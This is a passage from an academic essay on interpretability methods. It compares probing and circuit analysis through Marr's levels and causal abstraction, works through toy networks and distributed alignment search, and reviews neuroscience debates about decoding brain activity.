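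*Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by R. Thomas McCoy and others that shows what that level can add. The experimenters asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to count the letters in a list. The model was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The likely reason is that people write "30" more often than "29", and the model's basic training was to predict what people write. A circuit might show how the wrong number reaches the output, and a probe might show whether the right number was decodable along the way. But explaining why the errors favour 30 requires mentioning what the model was trained to do.

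The mango sentence raises the same issue. If GPT-2 small's function is to return the name that occurs only once, then the information about the object, which Zhang and colleagues found behind some of its errors, is interference. If its function is to predict the next word of ordinary text, the object is legitimate evidence, because what people write after "gave it to" may well depend on what "it" is. Neither probing nor circuit analysis can show which description of the task is right, though the results of both depend on which one is chosen.

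Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that a contribution from each level is not enough. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* criticises studies that find the components responsible for a behaviour without saying what those components do. One line of research had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but later experiments showed that intervening in the layers where a fact appeared to be was not a reliable way to edit it. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have misdescribed what those layers do because nobody had spelled out the whole procedure.

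Their remedy is "mutual constraints", which means letting findings at each level limit what one may propose at the others. In their example, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in processing speech, but they understood what each structure does only after proposing a series of computational steps for the structures to carry out.

Vilas and colleagues work through the recall of facts to show how this would go in a language model. At the computational level, the model receives a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital of", and returns the attribute that completes a true statement. A candidate algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France, raises the scores of everything associated with capitals, adds the scores together and picks the highest. Paris wins because it gains from both. Below the algorithm comes a list of basic operations,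 or "primitives". For this task the primitive might be a memory of paired vectors, in which one vector detects a pattern such as "France" and its partner promotes related words. At the implementation level, MLP layers and attention layers are both able to serve as memories of this kind. (The level of primitives revives, in altered form, the level of mechanisms in Marr and Poggio's original list.)

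The constraints work in both directions. If the proposed algorithm is correct, some vectors in the MLP layers should respond strongly to "France", and the vectors paired with them should promote words related to the country, so an experimenter knows what to look for. If the architecture cannot compute some function, that function is the wrong description of what the model does. Vilas and colleagues rely on these constraints much more than Marr did, and in their view researchers studying circuits and those studying representations cannot simply work separately and combine their results at the end.

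### Where do the methods belong?

Anyone who uses Marr's levels to divide the work between probing and circuit analysis has to decide which level each method belongs to. Writers who endorse the levels have assigned the two methods to them in almost every possible way.

| | Probing | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and Khakzar | Middle level, as the study of representations | Middle level, as the study of algorithms |
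| He and colleagues | Middle level | Implementation |
| Vilas and colleagues | Implementation, for probes that search for a few relevant neurons | Algorithm and implementation for the indirect object circuit; implementation for automated circuit-finding |
| Ku and colleagues | Implementation | Implementation |
| Millière and Buckner | No level given | Algorithm |
| Keller and Eisenmann | No level given | Algorithm |

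Ku and colleagues sort methods by the kind of evidence they produce. They assign behavioural evidence, such as error patterns and similarity judgments, to the algorithmic level, and nearly everything that requires looking inside the network to the implementation level. Marr had a similar view of what recordings and mistakes are evidence for. But Ku and colleagues also describe analysing whole populations of neurons as a bridge to the algorithmic level.

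Millière and Buckner think circuit research, like mechanistic interpretability in general, aims at algorithmic explanation. Such an explanation describes how information flows through a network and what operations the network performs on it, without the engineering details.

He and colleagues come closest to giving each method its own level, but they don't do so consistently. Their example of an implementation claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes the number of a sentence's subject, and the obvious way to establish that is to train a probe on those neurons. They mention probes again in their discussion of implementation, as a way to find out how information is distributed across layers.

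Chang and Bergen's (2023) survey *Language Model Behavior* covers what models do with controlled inputs, so they hardly need the distinction. They group work on internal representations, single neurons and attention heads as analysis at "the mechanistic level".

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as the physical system, since a neural network is software. If the implementation is the computer that runs the network, then neurons and attention heads are not physical parts, and interpretability researchers hardly ever study implementation. If the implementation is the network as its designers built it, then the heads are among its parts, and a study that locates a function in particular heads is about implementation. Vilas and colleagues take the latter view and say that one can recognise the implementation level by its vocabulary of MLP layers, attention heads and activation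 functions. Keller and Eisenmann take both views within a few pages, first describing the substrate of a language model as computer hardware made of logic gates and later classing the study of individual artificial neurons as implementational.

Vilas and colleagues argue that Marr's levels are also independent of the size of the parts being described, so patterns across thousands of neurons do not belong to a higher level than single neurons. Whether one describes a network by its neurons, its circuits or the movement of its whole population through a space of activations is a choice about how finely to divide the implementation. On this view, the contrast that Zou and colleagues draw between circuits and populations is not a contrast between Marr's levels.

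The main difficulty is that Marr's levels classify descriptions of a system, while these writers mostly use them to classify methods. One experiment can support descriptions at more than one level.

### Moving the procedure to other heads

A claim about a network is about the algorithm if it would remain true when other heads carried out the same procedure, and about implementation if it would become false. For example, a transformer layer adds up the outputs of its attention heads, so one could swap the weights of any two heads in the same layer without changing the network's answers. After the swap, the statement "the first head in this layer copies names" might be false, but "the network copies the name that occurs once" would still be true. A separately trained network could also follow the same procedure with different heads in different layers.

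Three sentences of the kind found in a circuit paper such as Wang and colleagues' come out differently:

- "Three heads in the late layers copy the recipient's name to the output." This would be false if other heads did the copying, so it is about implementation.
- "The network finds the names, suppresses the one that occurs twice and copies the one that remains." This would still be true, so it is about the algorithm.
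- "The S-Inhibition Heads pass on the position of the repeated name more than the name itself." This depends on what "S-Inhibition Heads" means. If it refers to four particular heads, the sentence would become false. If it refers to whichever heads do that job, the sentence would remain true, and it would describe the notation that the procedure uses.

The last sentence is typical of the literature, because circuit researchers name heads after their roles and then use the same name for both. Some readers will see a discovery about heads and others a discovery about a procedure, which partly explains the disagreements in the table.

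Probing results divide in the same way. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that predicted whether statements were true with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The claim that layer 12 activations reveal truth is about implementation, because it would be false if the network did the same work a few layers later. The claim that the network represents truth in a form that a linear classifier can read would still be true. Since both methods yield claims of both kinds, neither method belongs entirely to one level.

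To apply the test, one must already know what counts as the same procedure. In GPT-2 small, the Duplicate Token Heads and the Induction Heads detect the repeated name by different routes. These are two implementations of one step if the procedure is "find the names, suppress the repeated one, copy the other", but two algorithms if the procedure includes how the network compares the names. The backup heads are just as hard to classify. Marr counted tolerance of error as one way algorithms differ, so a spare means of copying the name might belong to the algorithm, but it might also be only the same step in a second place.

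These questions have answers for a network that somebody has programmed. Millière and Buckner mention RASP, a language for writing programs that can be compiled into the weights of a transformer. The program is the algorithm and the weights are its implementation. A trained network comes with no such program, so researchers have to decide how detailed their reconstruction should be. Vilas and colleagues propose primitives, which are operations that theory and experiment have independently shown to be basic. These would provide a stopping point, but Vilas and colleagues admit that primitives and algorithms are hard to tell apart because both are described in much the same vocabulary.

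He and colleagues suspect that the boundary between algorithm and implementation is less clear in artificial networks than in brains. Biological neurons are complicated enough to carry out one algorithm in many different ways, while artificial neurons do little more than add up weighted inputs. The boundary between algorithm and computation can be unclear too. Some image networks recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Such a network's function could be described as recognising objects, with the use of texture as part of its algorithm, or as recognising objects by texture. He and colleagues think either description may be justified.

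### Is there a representational level?

In the simplest version of the complementary view, probing studies a representational level and circuit analysis studies an algorithmic one. The main objection is that Marr put representation and algorithm on a single level, because a procedure makes sense only for a particular notation. Anyone who separates them is revising his framework and can't cite him in support.

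Marr's set of levels can be revised. Marr himself reduced four levels to three, and Poggio later suggested further levels for learning and evolution, as Vilas and colleagues point out. But a separate representational level needs its own argument, which would have to show that one can establish what a system represents without knowing what the system does with it. This is possible up to a point. Someone could notice that the positions of a wheel in an old mechanical cash register match the digits of the total before finding out how the register carries. But the positions are digits because the rest of the machine uses them as digits, for example by turning the next wheel when this one passes 9, and not because of the match alone. Davies and Khakzar accept something like this for networks when they include the contribution to behaviour in the semantic question.

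They also avoid the objection, since they put both questions in Marr's middle level rather than in separate levels. The complementary view survives in that form because asking what notation a system uses is different from asking what steps it follows, even within one level. A person who knows that a cash register works in decimal digits still doesn't know whether it adds column by column or looks up the answer in a table.

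The view loses some of its support, however. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that each level contributes something the others do not. It does not follow that two methods within one level are both necessary, or even that two questions require two methods. Wang and colleagues determined whether the signal carries a name or a position by patching, without a probe. Defenders of probing have to show, case by case, that it reveals something that patching would not have revealed, or would have revealed only with much more work.

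On this view, the work also can't be divided as cleanly. If the levels constrain one another only loosely, as Marr thought, a mistake at one level may do little harm at the others, but notation and procedure depend on each other much more closely. A team that wrongly concluded that GPT-2 small records the repeated name as a name would look for a step that matches names, and would misunderstand the suppression step if they found it.

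Finally, Marr's framework provides no way to check that the variable a probe finds is the one a circuit's steps act on. A probe might read the position of the repeated name from one direction in the activations while the Name Movers respond to another. To connect probe findings with circuits, Davies and Khakzar look to causal abstraction, which treats representations and operations as parts of a single causal model.

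## The view that they are stages of one explanation

A network follows an algorithm if it computes certain quantities and then uses them in certain ways. For example, an algorithm might find the position of a repeated name and then ignore the name at that position. If GPT-2 small follows this algorithm, some of its activations must encode the position, and later layers must use those activations to ignore the name there. A probe can provide evidence that the activations encode the position, and circuit experiments can provide evidence that later layers use them this way. On this view, both kinds of evidence support a single claim, and an explanation that lacks either is incomplete.

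Causal abstraction is an attempt to make that claim exact. Researchers had already used the general theory to ask when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated system, such as the weather or a brain. Atticus Geiger and various co-authors adapted it to neural networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) place the algorithms they look for at Marr's algorithmic level, between the network's arithmetic and its outward behaviour. They want a standard that rules out "just-so" stories, which are plausible but unconnected to what happens inside the network.

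### An algorithm as a causal model

The usual example is a task that interpretability researchers call hierarchical equality. David Premack introduced it in 1983, and psychologists have since used it to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs contain matching objects or neither does, and "no" if only one does. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds beside two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a circle beside a smiling and a frowning face. It is "no" for two diamonds beside a smiling and a frowning face. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but nobody has shown that pigeons can.

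The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as a causal model. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. Here the inputs A1, A2, A3 and A4 are each 0 or 1 and stand for the four objects. The other variables are:

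- B1, which is 1 if A1 = A2 and 0 otherwise;
- B2, which is 1 if A3 = A4 and 0 otherwise;
- C, which is 1 ("yes") if B1 = B2 and 0 ("no") otherwise.

For the input (0, 0, 1, 0), B1 is 1, B2 is 0, and C is 0.

An intervention replaces a mechanism with something else, in the simplest case a constant. If we hold B2 at 1, the second pair counts as a match whatever A3 and A4 are, and the answer depends only on the first pair. A causal model therefore specifies both the output for each input and what would happen if one of the steps came out differently.

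This extra content separates algorithms that behave identically. With only two kinds of object, one could also solve the puzzle by adding up the four numbers and answering "yes" if the total is even. That gives the right answer on all 16 inputs, but its only intermediate variable is the total, so it has no "first pair matches" variable to intervene on.

### The condition for abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard also build a small neural network by hand that solves the puzzle. It has four inputs (x1 to x4), two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer computes the differences within each pair:

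h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1),
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3).

So h1 + h2 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer compares these sums and also passes them on:

g1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2),
g3 = h1 + h2, g4 = h3 + h4.

The output is

y = max(0, g1 + g2 − 0.99 g3 − 0.99 g4),

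where 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The minus signs before the last two weights are essential. With plus signs, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would produce 1.98, a "no", although both pairs mismatch and the right answer is "yes". (With inputs of 0 and 1, the network could in fact do without g3 and g4. They become necessary if each object is a list of numbers, because two mismatched pairs can then mismatch by different amounts.)

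To compare the network with the algorithm, we need an alignment, which matches units to variables and gives a rule for translating their values. B1 corresponds to h1 and h2 together, and is 1 when they are equal. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way. C corresponds to y, and is 1 when y is 0. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer.

The algorithm *M* describes the network *N* correctly if two routes always lead to the same place. On one route, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's variables. On the other, we translate the intervention first, carry it out on the algorithm, and run that. In symbols,

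τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(M_ω(i)),

for every permitted intervention *i*. N_i is the network after the intervention, τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. When the condition holds, the two models agree about what happens and also about what would have happened.

An interchange intervention, which is the same operation as activation patching, is a convenient way to test this. Take (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base input and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, and give the base run the source's values of h1 and h2:

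| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 ("yes") |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 ("no") |
| Base with the source's h1 and h2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 ("no") |

The last row translates into B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0, where B1 is 0 because h1 and h2 differ. On the other route, setting h1 to 1 and h2 to 0 translates into setting B1 to 0. The algorithm then has B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so C is 0 and the two routes agree.

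In that swap, the network ended up with the source's answer. A more demanding case uses the base (0, 0, 1, 0) and the source (0, 1, 0, 0). Each has one matching and one mismatched pair, so the network answers "no" to both. After the swap, the first hidden layer holds 0, 1, 1, 0 and the second holds 0, 0, 1, 1. The weighted sum is −1.98, the output is 0, and the answer is "yes". The algorithm also gives "yes", because it now has two mismatched pairs. It would be hard to explain how two "no" runs combine to produce "yes" if these units did not carry the result of the first comparison.

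The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network when such an alignment gives every variable a separate group of units and the condition holds. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such alignment combines three simplifications. It leaves out some units, as ours did with the second hidden layer. It treats several units as one variable, as ours did with h1 and h2. It also treats several values as one, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different", although the network represents them differently depending on which member of the pair is larger.

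They also exhaustively checked a similar hand-built network that takes three shapes as input. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two. The network matched the algorithm in every case.

The mango sentence shows how such a test can decide between two notations. Suppose the base is "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and the source is "Pedro and Ana found a book. Pedro gave it to". If the network records the repeated name by position, replacing the base's record with the source's should make it rule out the first name in the base and answer "Kristi". If it records the name itself, the swap should make it rule out Pedro, who isn't in the base, so it should rule out neither Juana nor Kristi. The two algorithms give the same answer on every ordinary sentence but different results under this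 intervention.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

A trained network will rarely meet the condition exactly, so Millière and Buckner describe research on large language models as a search for approximate causal abstraction. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

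A score of 50% can be worthless, because units with no influence on the output can reach it. In the example with 16 inputs, there are 256 ways to combine a base with a source for B1. In half of them, the first pairs in the base and the source both match or both mismatch, so the swap should leave the answer unchanged, as it always would with units that have no influence.

The measure covers only the final answer, so it is less strict than the full condition, which also covers the intermediate variables. It also depends on which inputs the experimenter includes. A LessWrong post, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives a case in which a system's two inputs always happen to be equal. A simple causal model meets the formal condition on those inputs, but when the inputs differ, it gives 0 where the system gives 1. The post argues that being correct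 on the equal inputs is not enough, because the purpose of looking inside a system is to learn which algorithm it runs and use that knowledge to predict its behaviour elsewhere. That seems right, so anyone who reports a high accuracy should say which inputs it was measured on.

### Distributed alignment search

The hand-built network keeps each variable in its own units. Trained networks seldom do, because a single neuron usually contributes to several variables at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that has two inputs and decides whether both are 1. Its two hidden units are

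h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2, h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2,

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

The hypothesis is that the network stores the first input in one place and the second in another, then combines them. The natural alignment pairs h1 with the first input and h2 with the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the test replaces the base's value of h1 with the source's. After the corresponding swap, the algorithm has a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so it outputs "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false". This is the only one of the 16 possible swaps of h1 that fails, but it shows that the alignment isn't exact.

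A probe would not have revealed the problem. The value of h1 is at least 0.60 when the first input is 1 and at most 0 when the first input is 0, so a probe reading h1 alone would identify the first input every time. But h1 also depends partly on the second input, and this affects the output too.

The solution is to change the coordinates. The numerical values come from a rotation by 20 degrees, and rotating back gives

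y1 = 0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2, y2 = −0.34 h1 + 0.94 h2,

which equal x1 and x2 exactly, apart from rounding. If we swap y1 instead of h1 and then rotate back into the original coordinates, h1 is 0.60 and h2 is 1.28. The sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true". All the swaps now succeed. The algorithm was correct from the start, and the failed test had been due to the choice of coordinates.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it with a method called distributed alignment search, which works as follows:

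1. Choose a layer, an algorithm, and the number of rotated coordinates to assign to each variable.
2. Draw a base input and one or more source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out what the answer should be after the swap.
3. Rotate the activations from each run, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the sources, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error.

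The search changes only the rotation and leaves the network's weights fixed. It resembles training a linear probe, since both methods use labels and gradient descent to learn directions in the activations. But a probe's labels give the value of the variable, and the probe learns a direction that predicts it. In distributed alignment search, the labels give the answer the algorithm would produce after a swap, and the method learns directions along which swapping activations changes the network's answer to match.

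### Results in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on hierarchical equality, representing each object as a random list of numbers. The networks answered perfectly, even on objects absent from the training data. The researchers then asked whether the networks computed the two comparisons separately, as people might.

They found no good alignment with sets of neurons. A systematic search through neighbouring groups of neurons reached an accuracy of at most 60%, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to their learned rotation reached 73%. With the rotation, accuracy in the first hidden layer rose to 100% in a network with 16 neurons per layer, where each comparison took up 8 of the rotated coordinates. With only one coordinate per comparison, the accuracy was 88%. (These are the best of three searches, scored on the data used to find the rotation.) In the third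 layer, the scores were close to chance, which suggests that the network had combined the two comparisons by then.

They tested two other algorithms that also solve the puzzle. One computes only the first comparison as a separate step and leaves the rest to the end. It scored up to 99%, which doesn't conflict with the main result because it is the same algorithm with one variable left out. The other stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. It scored about 50%, so the test can rule out an algorithm even if it always gives the right answer.

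The search can try a huge number of rotations, so it could in principle have produced these results itself. To check, the researchers applied it to untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the puzzle. The search could not raise the accuracy above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues take the check as evidence that the method can't create new behaviour from random structure. This is convincing for the small networks, but the result for the large ones is a reason for caution, because the search also has a great many rotations to try in language models.

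A second experiment used BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, but "The people are not playing sitars" does not imply that they are not playing instruments. The hypothesised algorithm works out how the two words are related and reverses the result if the sentence contains a negation. The swaps matched the algorithm 100% of the time with a suitable rotation of the ninth layer's activations, compared with 51% for the closest alignment with individual neurons.

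The researchers then applied a second rotation to the directions they had aligned with the relation between the words. This split the directions into one part for each word, with about 97% accuracy, so BERT had apparently stored the two words separately at this point and compared them later. Swapping the stored words has the same effect on the answer as swapping the relation between them, which is why the first test gave a perfect result. In the hierarchical equality networks, a similar attempt to find the first object's identity inside the "first pair matches" directions did no better than chance, because those networks had stored the comparison itself.

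### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Geiger, Harding and Icard turn the formal condition into a philosophical principle, "No Computation without Abstraction". Under this principle, a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after a change of coordinates. They call any reversible change of coordinates, such as a rotation, a translation.

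The principle states a necessary condition. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept it as a minimal definition of implementation too, but they show how liberal that definition would be. A circuit for the puzzle might have two intermediate variables, D1, which records whether the first pair matches, and D2, which computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Neither records whether the second pair matches. Yet D1 and D2 are equal exactly when it does, so we can define a new variable, B2, from the two of them. In the new coordinates, the circuit follows the three-step algorithm perfectly. The interventions are more awkward, because setting B1 to 1 without changing B2 requires us to hold D1 at 1 and also rewire D2 so that it depends only on the second pair.

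Many people would deny that this circuit runs the three-step algorithm. The problem becomes much worse if any translation is allowed. A recent proof implies that, under mild assumptions, a network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for it. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond by distinguishing implementation from explanation. An algorithm may be a correct abstraction of a network under some contrived translation and still explain little about it.

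They argue that an algorithm explains mostly by helping us to predict. Suppose a child has solved the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we say that she compares the pairs and then compares the results. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to solve the puzzle with shapes and arrows. That prediction depends on her handling arrows with the same internal state that she used for faces. We would have no reason to make it if we had defined that state by some elaborate recoding unconnected to how she takes in new objects. They mention an experiment by Jing Huang and others that supports this in language models, where variables located with linear methods helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

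This position is sensible, but it gives up some of the exactness that made causal abstraction attractive. Researchers can calculate whether the two routes give the same result, but they have to judge whether a translation is close enough to how the network itself works, at least until someone has tested the predictions.

### Three meanings of "stages"

The claim that probing and circuit analysis are stages of one explanation could mean that researchers should first probe for a variable and then trace the circuit that uses it. The theory does not require this order. An alignment can come from a probe, a guess, trying groups of neurons one after another, or gradient descent. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a simple method that begins by training a linear probe under a penalty that makes it rely on few features. The features it picks become candidates for swapping. Distributed alignment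 search does not use a probe, and neither did Wang and colleagues when they found the position signal in GPT-2 small.

"Stages" could instead refer to the order of justification. On this reading, we must already have shown that the network encodes a variable before an experiment can show that the network uses it. The theory does not support this either, because a successful swap test establishes both. Suppose every swap matches the algorithm, and suppose the variable makes a difference to the algorithm's answer on at least one base input. Then two sources with different values of the variable must produce different activations at the chosen place. If the activations were the same, swapping them in would give the same answer both times, and the algorithm requires different answers. So some function can recover the variable from the activations, and nobody had to train a probe to find that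 out. (The function may be complicated. From BERT's two stored words one can work out how they are related, but perhaps not with a linear probe.)

Separate evidence about encoding is more useful when the test fails. The failure may mean that the algorithm is wrong, or only that the alignment is wrong, as in the 20-degree rotation example. If even a flexible probe can't find the variable anywhere in the layer, the algorithm is probably wrong about what the layer holds. If a probe finds it easily, a better alignment is worth looking for, although the network may encode the variable without using it.

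The theory does support reading encoding and use as two necessary parts of one complete claim. The alignment specifies which activations stand for the variable and how their values map to its values. The condition on interventions requires the rest of the network to treat those activations as the algorithm would treat the variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build the translation for an intermediate variable by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs and recording which activations go with which value. The resulting table works as a perfect probe. If two inputs produce the same activations but require different values of the variable, the table assigns conflicting values to those activations, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

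"Parts" is therefore a better word than "stages", and the parts are answers to two questions, not the results of two methods. A probe's score is not enough to establish the encoding part, since the probe may read a direction that later layers ignore. A standard circuit result also establishes less than people often suppose. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that the usual test of faithfulness corresponds to a causal model with only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether everything outside the circuit is disabled. No variable in that model represents the position of a name, so showing that 26 heads are enough to produce "Juana" does not yet describe an algorithm. Wang and colleagues supplied the missing variable through further experiments in which they changed positions and names separately.

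A successful abstraction can leave out most of what circuit researchers want to know. The three-step algorithm describes the hand-built network perfectly but has no variable for the second hidden layer, which does the comparing. Swapping h1 and h2 shows that something downstream depends on them, but not which units do or by what route. Researchers can add variables to the algorithm until it covers those units too, or use path patching, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues analyse as a sequence of nested interchange interventions, but the theory provides no rule for how much detail to include.

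Geiger, Harding and Icard think that an internal state has its content mainly because of its role in the computation, though many philosophers would add further conditions, such as that the state must be capable of being wrong. This view conflicts with what talk of stages also suggests, that we could settle what the activations represent before turning to the algorithm. In BERT, for example, researchers testing one algorithm took certain directions in the ninth layer to represent "the relation between the two words". They did not discover that the same directions represented "the first word and the second word" until they tried a more detailed algorithm.

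## What neuroscience learned from decoding and circuit tracing

The debate about artificial networks takes much of its vocabulary from neuroscience, including Marr's levels and the contrast between Hopfieldian and Sherringtonian explanation. Neuroscientists decoded brain activity and traced circuits long before anyone did either in a language model. Their experience suggests that either kind of evidence can mislead on its own, and that knowing what a group of cells represents can make its wiring much easier to understand.

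### Decoding from brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which roughly follows neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into blocks called voxels, typically more than 2 millimetres across, and gives one number for all the neurons in each. If researchers show a person stripes at one of two angles over many trials, they can train a linear classifier to predict the angle from the voxel values. This amounts to a linear probe with voxels in place of activations.

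Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) asked whether people use the information that a classifier can decode from their brains. They scanned people who were trying to tell shapes apart, and decoded the shape's category from early visual cortex, which maps the visual field, and from lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects. They reasoned that if people's answers depend on the decodable information, it should be easier to decode when they answer correctly. In lateral occipital cortex, they could decode the category on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. Early visual cortex showed no such difference. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) interpret this to mean that perhaps only the information in lateral occipital cortex drives behaviour.

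The experiment compared trials without changing anything in the brain, so a lapse of attention could have both blurred the lateral occipital pattern and caused the wrong answer. The result also doesn't mean that people could do without early visual cortex, which supplies the later area with most of its visual input. Showing that behaviour depends on an area isn't enough to show what the area represents. The retina is an extreme example, because its output contains everything that vision can act on, but in a format that later neurons can't easily use to guide action. Cutting the optic nerve would ruin anyone's performance, but that wouldn't show that the retina represents categories of shape.

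The answer also depends on the behaviour measured. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* (2008) compared brain activity with how similar people thought various shapes looked. The two matched in one part of the object-selective region but not in another. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher had found a link to performance in the second part but not the first. They used categories that were easy to tell apart, while the later study used subtler differences, so the region may handle coarse categories and fine similarities separately.

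### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues object to what they call the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if researchers can decode some information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They found it, stated or implied, in work by several of the people who developed decoding methods.

They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows. If a group of neurons represents something, other neurons must be able to read it, so whatever the brain represents must be decodable. Those other neurons probably add up weighted inputs, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can read the information, the brain presumably can too.

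Ritchie and colleagues accept that linear reading is biologically plausible, but they object that linear classifiers are "greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. For example, neuroscientists know that primary visual cortex (V1) represents the orientation of edges, and classifiers decode orientation well from fMRI, but nobody is sure how the classifiers do it. Neurons that respond most to the same angle form columns too fine for voxels to resolve directly. The classifier might rely on voxels happening to sample the columns unevenly, on a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or on activity at the edges of the image. So even when an area represents the decoded variable, the classifier may be reading something else.

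Decoding from fMRI is misleading about which brain area specializes in motion. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet Seymour and others decoded motion with 86% accuracy in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+. Failure to decode can also mislead. Single-neuron recordings show that cells in the front part of the macaque's face-processing system distinguish individual faces, but Dubois and others could not decode a face's identity there with fMRI.

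Linking decoded information to behaviour strengthens the case that the brain uses it, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think this is enough. Activity in V1 can predict whether someone is seeing a visual illusion, perhaps only because early processing affects the later processing that determines the person's answer. An area might also hold information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a format that needs further processing. They recommend testing whether the arrangement of activity patterns predicts behaviour through a psychological model. In one such model, people take longer to categorise cases close to the boundary between two categories. Carlson and Ritchie found that people did respond more slowly when the brain pattern lay closer to the classifier's boundary. This result isn't conclusive, as Ritchie and colleagues admit, but it is more informative than decoding accuracy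 alone because it tests the format of the information.

Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, are more sceptical. They imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier on brain scans to distinguish pictures of living things from pictures of non-living things. A second neuroscientist inherits the scans without the labels, notices that all the living things in the pictures are small and all the others large, and trains an equally accurate classifier for size. The same brain pattern would then count as representing "living" or "small", depending on which neuroscientist interprets it. A better experiment could separate these two properties, but some other property might still coincide with the one the researchers chose.

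They also doubt that mistakes can settle the matter, which bears on the experiment by Williams, Dang and Kanwisher. Marr valued mistakes as evidence about algorithms, but a person in a scanner may answer wrongly because she is tired or confused, or because she pressed the wrong button.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, agrees that researchers can often decode more than the brain can, but still thinks that content helps to explain what the brain does. Heemskerk proposes crediting a brain area only with content that later areas can decode. The main example is a macaque study by Chang and Tsao, who described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They found two types of cell that perform the same operation, a weighted sum of these numbers. One type responds mainly to shape and the other to appearance,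 so a description of the operation alone would not tell them apart. Their weights differ, but the weights explain little about face recognition until someone specifies which features they apply to. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells, but it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes this activity in the same way.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "represents", which can mean several things. Pohl and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a neural response being sensitive to a feature, specific to that feature, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that the brain uses the response downstream. Successful decoding is good evidence of sensitivity. The living-or-small example challenges specificity, and would still do so even if an experiment had shown that the brain uses the pattern.

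### The microprocessor

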